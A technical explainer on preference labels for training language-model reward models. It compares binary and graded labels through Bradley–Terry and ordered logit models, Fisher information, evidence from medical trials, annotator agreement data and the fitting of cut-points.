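# Graded versus binary preference labels, and user-specific cut-points for calibrating satisfaction predictions

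## What does a preference label record, and how does a model learn from it?

A preference label records how a person judged two responses to the same request. Developers of language models gather thousands of these labels because much of what people want from a chatbot is hard to put into rules. Few people could define a good explanation or a good story, but most can read two and say which they prefer. The simplest label records only which response the person preferred. A graded label also records how much better it was, on an ordered scale such as "much worse", "slightly worse", "tie", "slightly better", "much better". Two people who feel the same way may still choose different grades, a long-standing problem in survey research.

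### One comparison, written down twice

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) includes part of the guidelines given to its annotators, the people who judged the responses. In one example, the prompt is a request to describe photosynthesis and how plants cope with changing light. Response 1 describes the two stages of photosynthesis in a numbered list, then discusses low and high light separately. Response 2 gives much the same information in three short paragraphs. Both are correct, but Response 1 has a better layout and a few more facts.

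As a binary label, this comparison becomes: Response 1 chosen, Response 2 rejected. On a five-step scale it becomes "slightly better".

In another example from the same guidelines, the task is to list four ways to increase the emission of oxygen, marking the items with lower-case letters starting from d. Response 1 does this and is rated "much better". Response 2 uses capitals and recommends exercise, mistakenly claiming that respiration gives off oxygen. Without the grade, this label would be identical to the one in the previous example, where the responses differ in polish rather than correctness.

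Wang and colleagues used a form with three grades in each direction and no tie, because they wanted annotators to look harder at small differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a five-step version with a tie in the middle. Some laboratories collect grades and then either discard them before training or incorporate them using hand-set rules.

### Scores and the Bradley–Terry model

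To learn from such labels, a model needs some link between a person's choice and a number. The usual link starts by assuming that each response has a score, an unobserved number that stands for how good the response is to people in general or to one user. The score gap, written s, is the score of the first response minus the score of the second. The Bradley–Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers the first response:

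P(first preferred) = σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. A negative gap gives one minus the probability for the matching positive gap, so −1 gives 0.27. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the rule to Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929 with a "playing strength" for each competitor, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. In Zermelo's version, a competitor's probability of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. The score is the natural logarithm of the strength, so a gap of 1 means that one strength is about 2.7 times the other, and the stronger competitor wins with probability 2.7/3.7, or 0.73.

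*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one explanation of why the choice involves chance. Each annotator adds a private bias to each response's score and picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. (A normal distribution gives a similar model, which Thurstone proposed in 1927.) Under this interpretation, a probability of 0.73 means that 73% of annotators would choose the first response. Chance can also come from the same person choosing differently on different occasions, and a model of one user's preferences needs this second interpretation.

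Either way, the formula can only represent preferences that put responses in a single consistent order. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

### Fitting the scores

Maximum likelihood means choosing the scores that make the labels people actually gave as probable as possible. In the photosynthesis pair, the annotator chose Response 1. If the model puts the gap at s = 1, it gives that choice a probability of 0.73. The loss, which training minimizes, is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the gap were −1, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. At a gap of 3, the loss would be only 0.05.

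When a pair has only one label, a wider gap always lowers the loss. Disagreement between labels limits the gap. If 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 choose the first, the loss is lowest at a gap of log(73/27), just under 1. A gap of 3 would fit the 73 labels slightly better and the other 27 much worse.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects that Bradley–Terry infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose it, while the typical dataset compares a given pair of responses only once. Sun and colleagues note that a public chatbot arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 competitors, whereas a training set with N responses often has only N/2 comparisons.

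There is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response, so developers train a reward model, which computes the score from the text. Typically they take a language model and add a small final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Training lowers the average of −log σ(s) over all the pairs. Because the same network scores every response, training on one pair also changes the scores of other responses, including ones nobody has compared. The score gap for any one pair therefore depends a good deal on the other pairs.

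A reward model scores responses in place of a human judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-N selection is simpler because it doesn't train the language model further. The language model writes N responses, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

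### Order without spacing

A graded label sits on an ordinal scale, where the order of the answers is meaningful but the spacing between them is unknown. "Much better" is more than "slightly better", but the label doesn't record how much more. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that one could renumber the five steps of a satisfaction question as 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 without losing any information.

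Averages, however, depend on the numbers used to code the ratings. Suppose two users rate two answers. The first answer gets a 3 from both, and the second gets a 1 and a 4. With the ordinary codes 1 to 5, the first answer is ahead, 3 to 2.5. With the codes 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, the second answer is ahead, 8.5 to 7, even though neither user's ratings have changed. Averaging the codes assumes distances between ratings that the users never gave. Researchers have long disputed whether this matters for totals over many survey questions, which some consider robust enough to average. For a single question, Syiem and Velloso report broad agreement that the codes should not be averaged.

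In HelpSteer2, for example, Wang and colleagues coded the six grades as −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, then averaged the three most similar annotations for each pair and rounded the result. This coding makes the step from "slightly worse" to "slightly better" twice as long as the step from "slightly better" to "better". It also means that when two annotators answer −1 and a third answers +1, the average rounds to 0, a tie, which the form did not offer as an answer. About 22% of the pairs were rounded to 0, and the team left them out of training. Dropping pairs on which people disagree may well be sensible, but a zero produced by averaging is not the same as a person judging the two responses equally good.

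### Two scales that look alike

A graded comparison records how strongly a rater prefers one response to another, while a star rating records how satisfied the rater is with a single response. Both are ordinal, and both can appear on a screen as five boxes in a row.

In a comparison, the answer depends on the score gap. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, model it with boundaries on the line of possible gaps, and the stretch around zero is the tie. Call these boundaries gap cut-points. A user with gap cut-points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 would call a gap of 1 "slightly better". A user with cut-points at −3, −1.5, 1.5 and 3 would call the same gap a tie. (In an ordered logit model, which applies the logistic function to each cut-point minus the gap, the boundaries set the probabilities of the answers and don't dictate them.)

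There are signs that people differ in this way. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used annotators from two companies. Labels from one company clustered around "better" in either direction, while those from the other clustered near the tie. The first company may have trained its annotators to give firmer verdicts. But the second company's annotators worked on different prompts, in other languages and possibly easier, so the responses they compared may have been closer in quality. The data cannot separate differences in scale use, meaning people's answering habits, from differences in the prompts and responses they judged.

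A rating depends on the score of a single response. Boundaries on the score line, called level cut-points, determine whether that response earns three stars, four stars, or the word "satisfied". Syiem and Velloso describe users who move easily from 3 to 4 but keep 5 for something exceptional. Such a user's cut-point between 4 and 5 lies far above the one between 3 and 4.

The HelpSteer2 annotators rated each of two responses for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then compared them. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the graded preference and the difference between the ratings. Yet among pairs whose two responses had the same helpfulness rating, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one of them. This would be expected if two scores can differ and still fall between the same pair of level cut-points. A comparison can therefore show differences that ratings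 don't, though it also loses some information that ratings keep.

### What no comparison can reveal

Add the same constant c to every score a user holds. The gap between responses with scores a and b becomes (a + c) − (b + c), which is a − b again. The constant has gone, and every predicted choice is the same as before. Consider two users, both of whom count as satisfied when a response scores above 0:

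| User | Score of first response | Score of second response | Gap | Chance of choosing the first | Satisfied with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | both |
| Ben | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.73 | neither |

Ann and Ben would produce the same comparisons on this pair, and on any other pair where their scores for both responses differ by the same constant of 3. Grades don't help, because the cut-points apply to the gap between the two responses' scores, which is the same for Ann and Ben. Even a million comparisons from Ben would not show that he dislikes every response he compares. If users only compare responses to the same prompt, as is usual, the constant cancels even if it varies from prompt to prompt.

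Statisticians set the undetermined constant by convention, either making the scores sum to zero or fixing one item's score at zero, as Fang and colleagues describe. The resulting zero has no connection with satisfaction.

The HelpSteer2 guidelines include an example in which both responses are wrong. The prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. One response says 8pm and the other 10pm, but the right answer is 4am or 5am the next day, depending on daylight saving. A forced choice would still make one of them the "chosen" response. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often merely better than the alternative shown. For such cases, the HelpSteer2 form had an extra option, "Neither response is valid", which let annotators judge level within a comparison. Wang and colleagues excluded those answers from the final preference data. Learning whether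 a person is satisfied requires asking about a single response or finding some other evidence of level.

### Right order, wrong probability

Ranking accuracy and calibration are two ways to judge a model's predictions. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response the person preferred. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the cases it gives a 70% probability occur. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for testing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, measures the two separately. To measure calibration, it uses the common method of sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between predicted and observed rates, with more weight on bins that contain more predictions.

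Suppose a reward model scores the first response 0.85 higher than the second in each of 100 pairs. That gap means a 70% chance that people choose the first response, and they do choose it in 70 of the pairs. Accuracy is 70% and calibration is perfect. Multiplying every score by three keeps the order within each pair, so accuracy stays at 70%, but the model now gives a 93% chance to a choice people make 70% of the time.

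This would not matter for best-of-N selection, which Sun and colleagues argue requires only the correct ranking of responses. It matters a great deal for predicting how likely a particular user is to be satisfied. Accurate ranking and good calibration do tend to go together. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) found a strong but imperfect correlation between reward models' calibration and their benchmark accuracy.

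Predictions can also be calibrated on average but miscalibrated for every group. Thies and colleagues illustrate this with weather forecasts. Two kinds of day both get a 30% chance of rain, but it rains on 20% of the first kind and 40% of the second. If there are equal numbers of each, the forecast looks calibrated overall. Similarly, if half of a chatbot's users are satisfied with 90% of its answers and the other half with 50%, a prediction of 70% for everyone is calibrated overall but wrong for every user.

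## How much more does a graded answer tell than a binary one?

A label helps in learning scores to the extent that it narrows down the score gap between two responses. A choice between two answers can carry at most 1 bit of information, and a choice among five at most log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. These figures don't show that a five-step label is more than twice as useful as a binary one, because they are upper limits on how much the answers can vary, and some of that variation is chance. If two responses are equally good, for example, the binary label under the Bradley–Terry model is a fair coin toss, which reaches the full 1 bit. Someone who already knew that the responses were equal could not predict the label, and would learn nothing about the score gap from seeing it.

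### How sharply one answer pins down the gap

Fisher information measures how much an answer reveals about the gap s. It is the average squared rate at which the answer's log-probability changes with s. If a small change in s would noticeably shift the probabilities of the answers, a few answers are enough to estimate s accurately. With n independent labels on a pair, each carrying information I, the standard error of a good estimate of s is about 1/√(nI).

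The ordered logit model gives a simple formula for I. Let F_k = σ(c_k − s) be the probability of an answer in category k or below, where c_k is the cut-point at the top of category k. The probability of category k itself is p_k = F_k − F_(k−1), with F = 0 below the lowest category and F = 1 at the highest. The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), so

dp_k/ds = F_(k−1)(1 − F_(k−1)) − F_k(1 − F_k) = p_k (F_k + F_(k−1) − 1)

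Dividing by p_k gives the rate of change of log p_k. Squaring that and averaging over the answers gives

I = Σ p_k (F_k + F_(k−1) − 1)²

To simplify this, cut the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of length p_1, p_2 and so on, which makes the F values the ends of the pieces. The integral of (2u − 1)² over piece k is p_k (F_k + F_(k−1) − 1)² + p_k³/3. Over the whole interval the integral is 1/3. Adding up the pieces and rearranging leaves

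I = (1 − Σ p_k³) / 3

So the information in an answer depends only on how evenly the probability is spread over the categories. For a binary label, the formula reduces to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at s = 0. Three equally likely answers give 0.296, five give 0.320, and an infinitely fine scale would give 0.333. At a gap of zero, a binary label therefore carries three quarters of the most information any scale could carry.

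The results are very different for clear pairs. The next table uses gap cut-points at −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the middle category is a tie.

| True gap s | Information in a binary label | Information in a five-step label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.293 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.296 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.290 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.273 | 6.0 |

At a gap of 3, 95% of binary labels favour the first response, and that share would be much the same at a gap of 4. Answers on the five-step scale still vary: half are "much better" and most of the rest are "slightly better". With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is 0.47 for binary answers and 0.19 for graded ones.

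Most of the small gain on close pairs comes from the tie option. A form with only "first", "tie" and "second", and boundaries at ±1, gives 0.287 at s = 0. A single binary label fits best when the gap is infinitely wide, whereas a tie makes wide gaps improbable in both directions. "Slightly better" also bounds the gap on both sides, and with these cut-points it is most probable at a gap of 2. But a form with four answers, no tie, and cut-points at −2, 0 and 2 gives 0.295 at s = 0, so by this measure HelpSteer2's ban on ties may not have lost much information.

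Grading helps most with clear pairs, where the better response is already obvious. The extra information isn't needed to choose between those two responses, but it helps rank responses that nobody has compared directly. Suppose 100 people compare A with B, and 100 others compare C with B. If A is better than B by 3 and C is better than B by 2, then A is better than C by 1. Binary labels give an estimate of that difference with a standard error of 0.56, which leaves real doubt about whether A is better than C at all. Graded labels reduce the standard error to 0.27.

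All these figures assume that the cut-points are known. The model's probabilities depend only on the differences c_k − s, so adding 1 to the gap and to every cut-point leaves them unchanged. Assuming that raters treat the first and second positions alike removes this ambiguity by making the cut-points symmetric around zero, but their spacing is still unknown. If half of a rater's answers on a pair are "much better", the gap could be 3 with a cut-point at 3, or 4 with a cut-point at 4, and only the rarer answers could distinguish these cases. A binary label avoids the problem because symmetry puts its one boundary at zero. A developer with thousands of labels can easily estimate shared cut-points. For a single user with a dozen labels, uncertainty about the cut-points may cancel much of the gain from graded answers on clear pairs.

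### What medical trials lose by cutting a scale in two

Medical statisticians know this problem as dichotomising: a trial records an ordered outcome, such as death, severe disability, moderate disability or good recovery, and then analyses it as good or bad. The same sum of cubes appears in a sample-size formula that Whitehead published in 1993. White, Marley-Zagar and colleagues (2023), in *artcat*, give it in a general form. For two groups of equal size it becomes

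n = 12 (z_(1−α/2) + z_(1−β))² / (d² (1 − Σp³))

Here d is the treatment effect as a log odds ratio, each p is the share of patients in one category, averaged over the two groups, and the z terms depend on the significance level and power the researchers want. Since 1 − Σp³ is three times the Fisher information, halving the information doubles the number of patients needed. The University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* works through Whitehead's first example, in which about 29%, 49%, 15% and 7% of patients fall into four categories. The software gives an efficiency of 0.857 compared with a continuous outcome, and this efficiency is exactly 1 − Σp³.

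The gain from a graded answer depends heavily on which category is split. White and colleagues consider a trial in which 40% of control patients and 20% of treated patients are expected to have a bad outcome. For a 90% chance of detecting that difference, the trial needs 216 patients if the outcome is binary. Separating out the very worst outcomes, which 1% of control patients have, leaves the number at 216, and separating a further 9% lowers it only to 212. But splitting the good outcome, which 60% of control patients have, into two equal halves lowers it to 154. On a clear preference pair, "first is better" is a large category of this kind.

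The estimated loss from a binary cut also depends on the assumed noise. *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), a survey study, cites the classic benchmark that splitting a normally distributed measure at its median loses about 36% of the explained variance, so a study needs about 1.57 times as many people. With logistic noise, the best possible split loses 25%, and a study needs 1.33 times as many people.

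Losses in practice are about this size. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, the protocol for a review of trial methods, cites Armstrong and Sloan's finding that a binary analysis gives an odds ratio with 25–50% more variance than an ordinal one. *Ordinal outcome analysis improves the detection of between-hospital differences in outcome* cites earlier work on trials in which ordinal analysis reduced the sample size needed by up to 40%. Even so, *Role of the Proportional Odds Assumption for the Analysis of Ordinal Outcomes* reports that about a third of the trials in a recent review of acute neurological disease collapsed their ordinal outcomes into two categories.

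*The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026) summarises a study by Erik, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 randomised trials. Two thirds had a binary outcome. Those trials were larger on average than trials with a numerical outcome, yet their standard errors were also larger. The trials differed in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than analysing the same patients with both a binary and a numerical outcome.

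Roozenbeek, Lingsma and colleagues (2011), in *The added value of ordinal analysis in clinical trials*, did this with data from 9,554 patients in a trial of corticosteroids after head injury. The usual split into favourable and unfavourable outcomes gave an odds ratio of 1.09 for harm, which was not statistically significant (P = 0.096). An ordinal analysis with four categories gave 1.15 (P = 0.0007). Its Wald statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, was 2.05 times as large. They interpreted that ratio as the gain in information, but part of the increase comes from the larger estimated effect. Going by the published confidence intervals, the variance fell by a factor of about 1.6.

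That is still more than the 1.26 the formula gives for the trial's overall outcome shares. The explanation Roozenbeek and colleagues give for the benefit in general probably applies here. Patients with a very good or very bad outlook will almost certainly end up on one side of a fixed split whatever the treatment does. They are the trial's equivalent of clear pairs, and they contribute much information only on an ordinal scale.

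Film ratings offer a test closer to preference data. Winn's *Modelling star ratings* trains a recommender model that learns each film's position on a few underlying traits. The model located 539 films to within a set precision when trained on the original star ratings, compared with 158 when trained only on likes and dislikes. Using the stars clearly improved its ranking of films, but only slightly improved its accuracy in predicting likes and dislikes. These were ratings of single films rather than comparisons, and the precision is the model's own estimate.

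### When one gap is the wrong model

In the head-injury trial, however, a binary split between death and survival did better than the ordinal analysis, with a Wald statistic of 4.16, because the harm showed most strongly in deaths. In the simulations in *Model-Assisted Bayesian Estimators of Transparent Population Level Summary Measures for Ordinal Outcomes* (2025), every binary outcome had less power than the ordinal ones whenever the treatment shifted all the boundaries by the same odds ratio. When it didn't, a binary split sometimes did better if it fell where the effect was concentrated.

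Proportional odds is the assumption that one odds ratio applies at every boundary. For preference labels, it means that the same score gap applies to both the step from "tie" to "slightly better" and the step from "slightly better" to "much better". This assumption may not hold. White and colleagues warn that if a treatment keeps people out of hospital but doesn't prevent deaths, an ordinal analysis may wrongly suggest that it does. In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, layout was enough to make one response slightly better, and a mistake about respiration helped make another much worse. If layout moves raters across the lower boundary but hardly ever across the upper one, a model with one gap will misjudge how often layout leads to a "much better" rating. *Statistical analyses of ordinal outcomes in randomised controlled trials*, the review that followed the protocol of the same name, notes that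 forcing proportional odds can make some category probabilities too high and others too low.

The amount of chance in people's answers may also vary. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let it differ from prompt to prompt, and point out that binary choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the gap to the noise. A gap of 1 with ordinary noise and a gap of 2 with twice the noise both lead 73% of people to choose the first response. Besides adding precision, graded answers could distinguish these cases if the cut-points stay at ±1 and ±3. In the first case, 38% of answers are ties and 14% are "much better" in either direction, compared with 20% and 45% in the second. Telling the cases apart takes several answers per prompt, though, and most prompts in the training data that Khorasani and colleagues used have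 only one pair.

### Do people agree about degree?

Extra grades add no information if people choose among them at random. The usual measure of agreement is quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so "much better" against "much worse" counts far more heavily than "slightly better" against "slightly worse".

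For HelpSteer2's six grades, Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.489 before any cleaning. Keeping only the most similar annotations for each pair, and dropping pairs where even those differed widely, raised kappa to 0.843. Also excluding pairs whose grades averaged zero raised it to 0.878. Wang and colleagues report 0.890 for the later HelpSteer3 data, after similar filtering of outliers and large disagreements. Because removing disagreements necessarily raises agreement, 0.489 is the better guide to how informative one more annotator's grade would be.

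In MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs, four annotators rated each pair on a scale with a tie and two degrees of preference in each direction. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report an inter-annotator agreement (kappa) of only 0.268 for this dataset. For HelpSteer2, they derived preferences from the difference between two helpfulness ratings and found a kappa of 0.389.

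A single kappa cannot show whether people disagree about direction or degree, but Zhang and colleagues also counted direct conflicts. After they set aside pairs where every answer was a tie or a slight preference, annotators favoured opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs. So one person's strong preference doesn't guarantee that another will prefer the same response.

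This is partly an argument for grades, because binary labels make a two–two split over a trivial difference look identical to a two–two split between people who feel strongly. The disagreement is also a problem for the formula, which assumes a single gap between the two answers, with random variation around it. When Zhang and colleagues read examples of disagreement, they traced most of them to matters such as length, technical level or a vague prompt, rather than to mistakes. Annotators who disagree for such reasons may each be consistent.

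Measuring how consistent a person's judgments are requires asking them again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to each of their own past questions, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of these comparisons in total. They picked the same side in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had said "slightly better". With so few cases, the difference could easily be luck. A switch from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent.

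The study dropped the slight preferences and trained on the 291 clear ones. This gives a cleaner test set, but it is a doubtful way to judge the labels, because people should reverse themselves more often when the gap is small. Ignoring ties, the Bradley–Terry model would produce repeat rates of 59% and 74% at gaps of about 0.9 and 1.7. A binary label carries information of 0.21 and 0.13 at those gaps, so the less repeatable label gives more information about the size of the gap. If the difference in repeat rates is real, it suggests that the grades are meaningful. The repeat test counted only direction, however, so it doesn't show whether people would say "much" again.

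Suppose that asking for a grade makes people's judgements noisier overall, including their judgements of direction, and that the cut-points stay at ±1 and ±3. At s = 0, about 9% more noise would make a five-step label no more informative than a binary one. At s = 3, the noise would have to be about two and a half times as large. If only the degrees are noisy and the form has no tie option, an analyst can recover the binary labels by discarding the degrees. The risk in that case is using a model that gives the degrees too much weight.

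### The price of a label

For long chatbot responses, reading probably takes much longer than choosing a grade. In HelpSteer3, the conversation leading up to the responses averages 2,638 characters and each response 1,695, so reading the conversation and two responses means about 6,000 characters, or roughly four minutes for English text. Wang and colleagues also asked annotators to write a reason of 10 to 50 words and encouraged them to check facts online. Picking one of six options instead of one of two should add only seconds, but HelpSteer3 can't confirm this because its annotators used only the graded form. Teaching thousands of people what "much better" means also takes time, which timing a single answer would not capture.

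Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned $14 an hour to judge up to 15 pairs in about half an hour. For someone who judged all 15, that is about two minutes and 47 cents per pair, including any set-up time. If a five-step answer added ten seconds to a two-minute comparison, each pair would cost 8% more. By the table above, a graded answer is worth the extra cost if it adds less than 17% at a gap of zero, or less than about 50% at a gap of 1.

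More binary labels can still be better than fewer graded ones when items are short. If a comparison takes five seconds, a grade that takes three more doesn't add enough information on close pairs to justify the time. Binary labels can also be better for choosing between two systems of nearly equal quality, because most pairs will be close and the only question is which system wins. And if the goal is to measure disagreement between people, a second person's binary answer provides information that a more detailed answer from the first person can't.

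Extra labels also have diminishing returns. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts rate 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs, with ties allowed. The experts agreed with each other more closely when their rankings came from comparisons, with a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement from 0 to 1) of 0.795, against 0.697 for ratings. The comparisons took 45,900 judgements and the ratings 3,750, but the comparisons kept their advantage when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. The study used only half of the possible pairs, and in a simulated check the resulting ranking correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all of them, so doubling the number of comparisons would have changed the ranking very little.

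## How does an ordinal model turn answers into a likelihood?

The Bradley–Terry model gives a probability for each of two answers. Learning from graded answers requires a probability for every grade, all computed from the same score gap, and the ordered logit model provides them. Its basic form has one set of cut-points for everybody, and the answers determine both the cut-points and the scores.

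### One gap, five probabilities

Imagine that a person comparing two responses perceives the true gap s plus some random noise, and gives the grade whose band on the gap line contains the result. Gouvert, Oberlin and Févotte (2020), in *Ordinal Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Recommendation*, derive the general formula from this picture. Number the grades from 1 (much worse) to 5 (much better). An answer of grade k or lower means that s plus the noise is below c_k, the cut-point at the top of that grade, so the noise is below c_k − s. With logistic noise, this has the probability F_k = σ(c_k − s), the formula behind the earlier figures for Fisher information. Grade k itself again has the probability

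p_k = F_k − F_(k−1) = σ(c_k − s) − σ(c_(k−1) − s)

With cut-points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and a gap of 1, the probability of "slightly better" or lower is σ(2 − 1), or 0.73. The probability of "tie" or lower is σ(0.5 − 1), or 0.38. The difference, 0.35, is the probability of "slightly better" itself.

| Answer | Band on the gap line | Probability at s = 1 | Loss if a person gives this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
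| Much better | above 2 | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 0.35 | 1.04 |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.63 |
| Slightly worse | −2 to −0.5 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Much worse | below −2 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The loss is −log p_k, the negative log-likelihood of the answer. Minimising the sum of this loss over all comparisons is maximum likelihood estimation, as with binary labels. Gouvert and colleagues trace the logistic version to Walker and Duncan in 1967 and credit a 1980 paper by McCullagh with popularising it as the "proportional odds model". Replacing the logistic noise with normal noise gives the ordered probit model.

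*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) applied the model to comparisons. Its main example is a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs, on a seven-grade scale from strong preference for one ribbon to strong preference for the other. The fitted cut-points were ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40. The best ribbon scored 0.89 and the worst −1.05, a gap of 1.94. From that gap, the model predicts that 11.6 of the 30 secretaries would strongly prefer the best ribbon and 11.0 would moderately prefer it. The actual numbers were 12 and 13.

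These cut-points are very unevenly spaced. The band for a mild preference is 0.46 wide, and the band for a moderate one is 1.57 wide. With logistic noise, a band of width w has a probability of at most tanh(w/4), so the probability of "mild" is never more than 0.11. At least one of the seven grades must have a probability of 1/7 (0.14) or more, so "mild" is not the most likely answer at any gap. The secretaries did use it sparingly, giving 52 mild preferences and 135 moderate ones in 300 comparisons. An analyst who coded the grades as −3 to 3 would have missed the uneven spacing.

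The published counts aren't broken down by secretary. If some secretaries called a preference strong more readily than others, the fitted cut-points describe a mixture of their habits and may not match any one secretary's.

### How each answer moves the gap

Training raises the probability of the answers people gave by adjusting the gap. The strength and direction of one answer's pull on s is the derivative of log p_k. The calculation of Fisher information already contained this derivative:

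pull on s = F_k + F_(k−1) − 1

A positive pull widens the gap in favour of the first response. The next table compares a binary label for the first response with three graded answers, using the same cut-points.

| Current gap | Binary label | Much better | Slightly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.11 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | −0.32 | −0.74 |
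| 4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | −0.85 | −0.96 |

A binary label always pushes the gap wider, but the push weakens as the gap grows. "Much better" does the same, with the binary curve shifted 2 units to the right. "Slightly better" pulls the gap towards the middle of its band, at 1.25, and a tie pulls it towards zero. If the model predicts a gap of 4, a binary label barely changes it, while "slightly better" pulls it back strongly.

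Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found the same pattern in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their versions with ties, wins widen the gap and ties shrink it. Ordinary DPO has no equivalent of this shrinking effect.

Each answer also widens its own band by pushing the upper cut-point up and the lower one down. At a gap of 1, "slightly better" pushes the cut-point at 2 up with a strength of 0.56 and the one at 0.5 down with a strength of 0.66. Answers in the neighbouring grades push the other way, and each cut-point settles where the pushes balance.

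### Fitting scores and cut-points together

Afsharrad and colleagues fit this model to preference data for language models. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The reward model scores both responses in each pair of a batch, and subtraction gives the gaps.
2. The program computes the cut-points from unrestricted numbers a_1, a_2 and so on. The first positive cut-point is exp(a_1), the second is exp(a_1) + exp(a_2), and the negative cut-points mirror them.
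3. It computes the loss from the gaps, the cut-points and the grades people gave, and adds a penalty on large cut-points.
4. It updates the reward model's weights and the a's at the same time.

The exponentials keep the cut-points in order because exp(a) is always positive, which makes each cut-point higher than the last. If training adjusted the cut-points directly, two could end up in the wrong order, and the grade between them would get a negative probability. For the example above, a_1 = −0.69 and a_2 = 0.41 give cut-points of 0.5 and 2. Very negative values of a can still make a band so narrow that it causes numerical problems. Training can instead adjust the cut-points directly and then move them to the nearest set with some minimum spacing, but this requires solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

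Afsharrad and colleagues also tried updating the cut-points only once every 10, 50 or 100 steps, but updating everything together generally worked as well or better. The cut-points needed a learning rate of 0.001, a thousand times the rate for the reward model. Under a light penalty, the cut-points, especially the outer ones, tended to stay still for long stretches and then jump. The scores became unreliable during the jumps, and the team excluded models saved at those moments.

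The formula for p_k needs some care in code. If the gap is about −40 and the answer is a tie, both logistic terms round to 1, their difference is 0, and the logarithm is infinite. An equivalent form for the middle grades avoids the subtraction:

p_k = σ(c_k − s) × σ(s − c_(k−1)) × (1 − e^(−w)), where w = c_k − c_(k−1)

The first two factors depend on the gap's distance from each end of the band, and the third depends only on the band's width.

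### Symmetric or free cut-points

Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the gap and turns "much better" into "much worse". If position makes no difference to people, the probability of "much worse" at gap s must equal the probability of "much better" at gap −s. The first probability is σ(c_1 − s), and the second is 1 − σ(c_4 + s), which equals σ(−c_4 − s). These are equal at every gap only if c_1 = −c_4, and the same argument gives c_2 = −c_3. Agresti builds this symmetry into the model. With an even number of grades, this symmetry makes the middle cut-point zero, and with only two grades the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

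Free cut-points don't have to be symmetric, so a model of the seven grades in Afsharrad and colleagues' data must estimate six numbers instead of three. They justify this option by suggesting that people may be more cautious about strong praise than about strong criticism. That is plausible for ratings of single responses but not for comparisons, because "Response 1 is much better" and "Response 2 is much worse" are the same answer. If the cut-points for comparisons are lopsided, the cause must be related to position, such as which response people read first.

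A position effect can be represented with fewer parameters. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes the usual method, which adds a constant to the gap, as is done for home advantage in sport or White's advantage in chess. Adding 0.3 in favour of the first response has the same effect as lowering every cut-point by 0.3. Three symmetric cut-points and this constant make four parameters, which cover the most likely kind of asymmetry.

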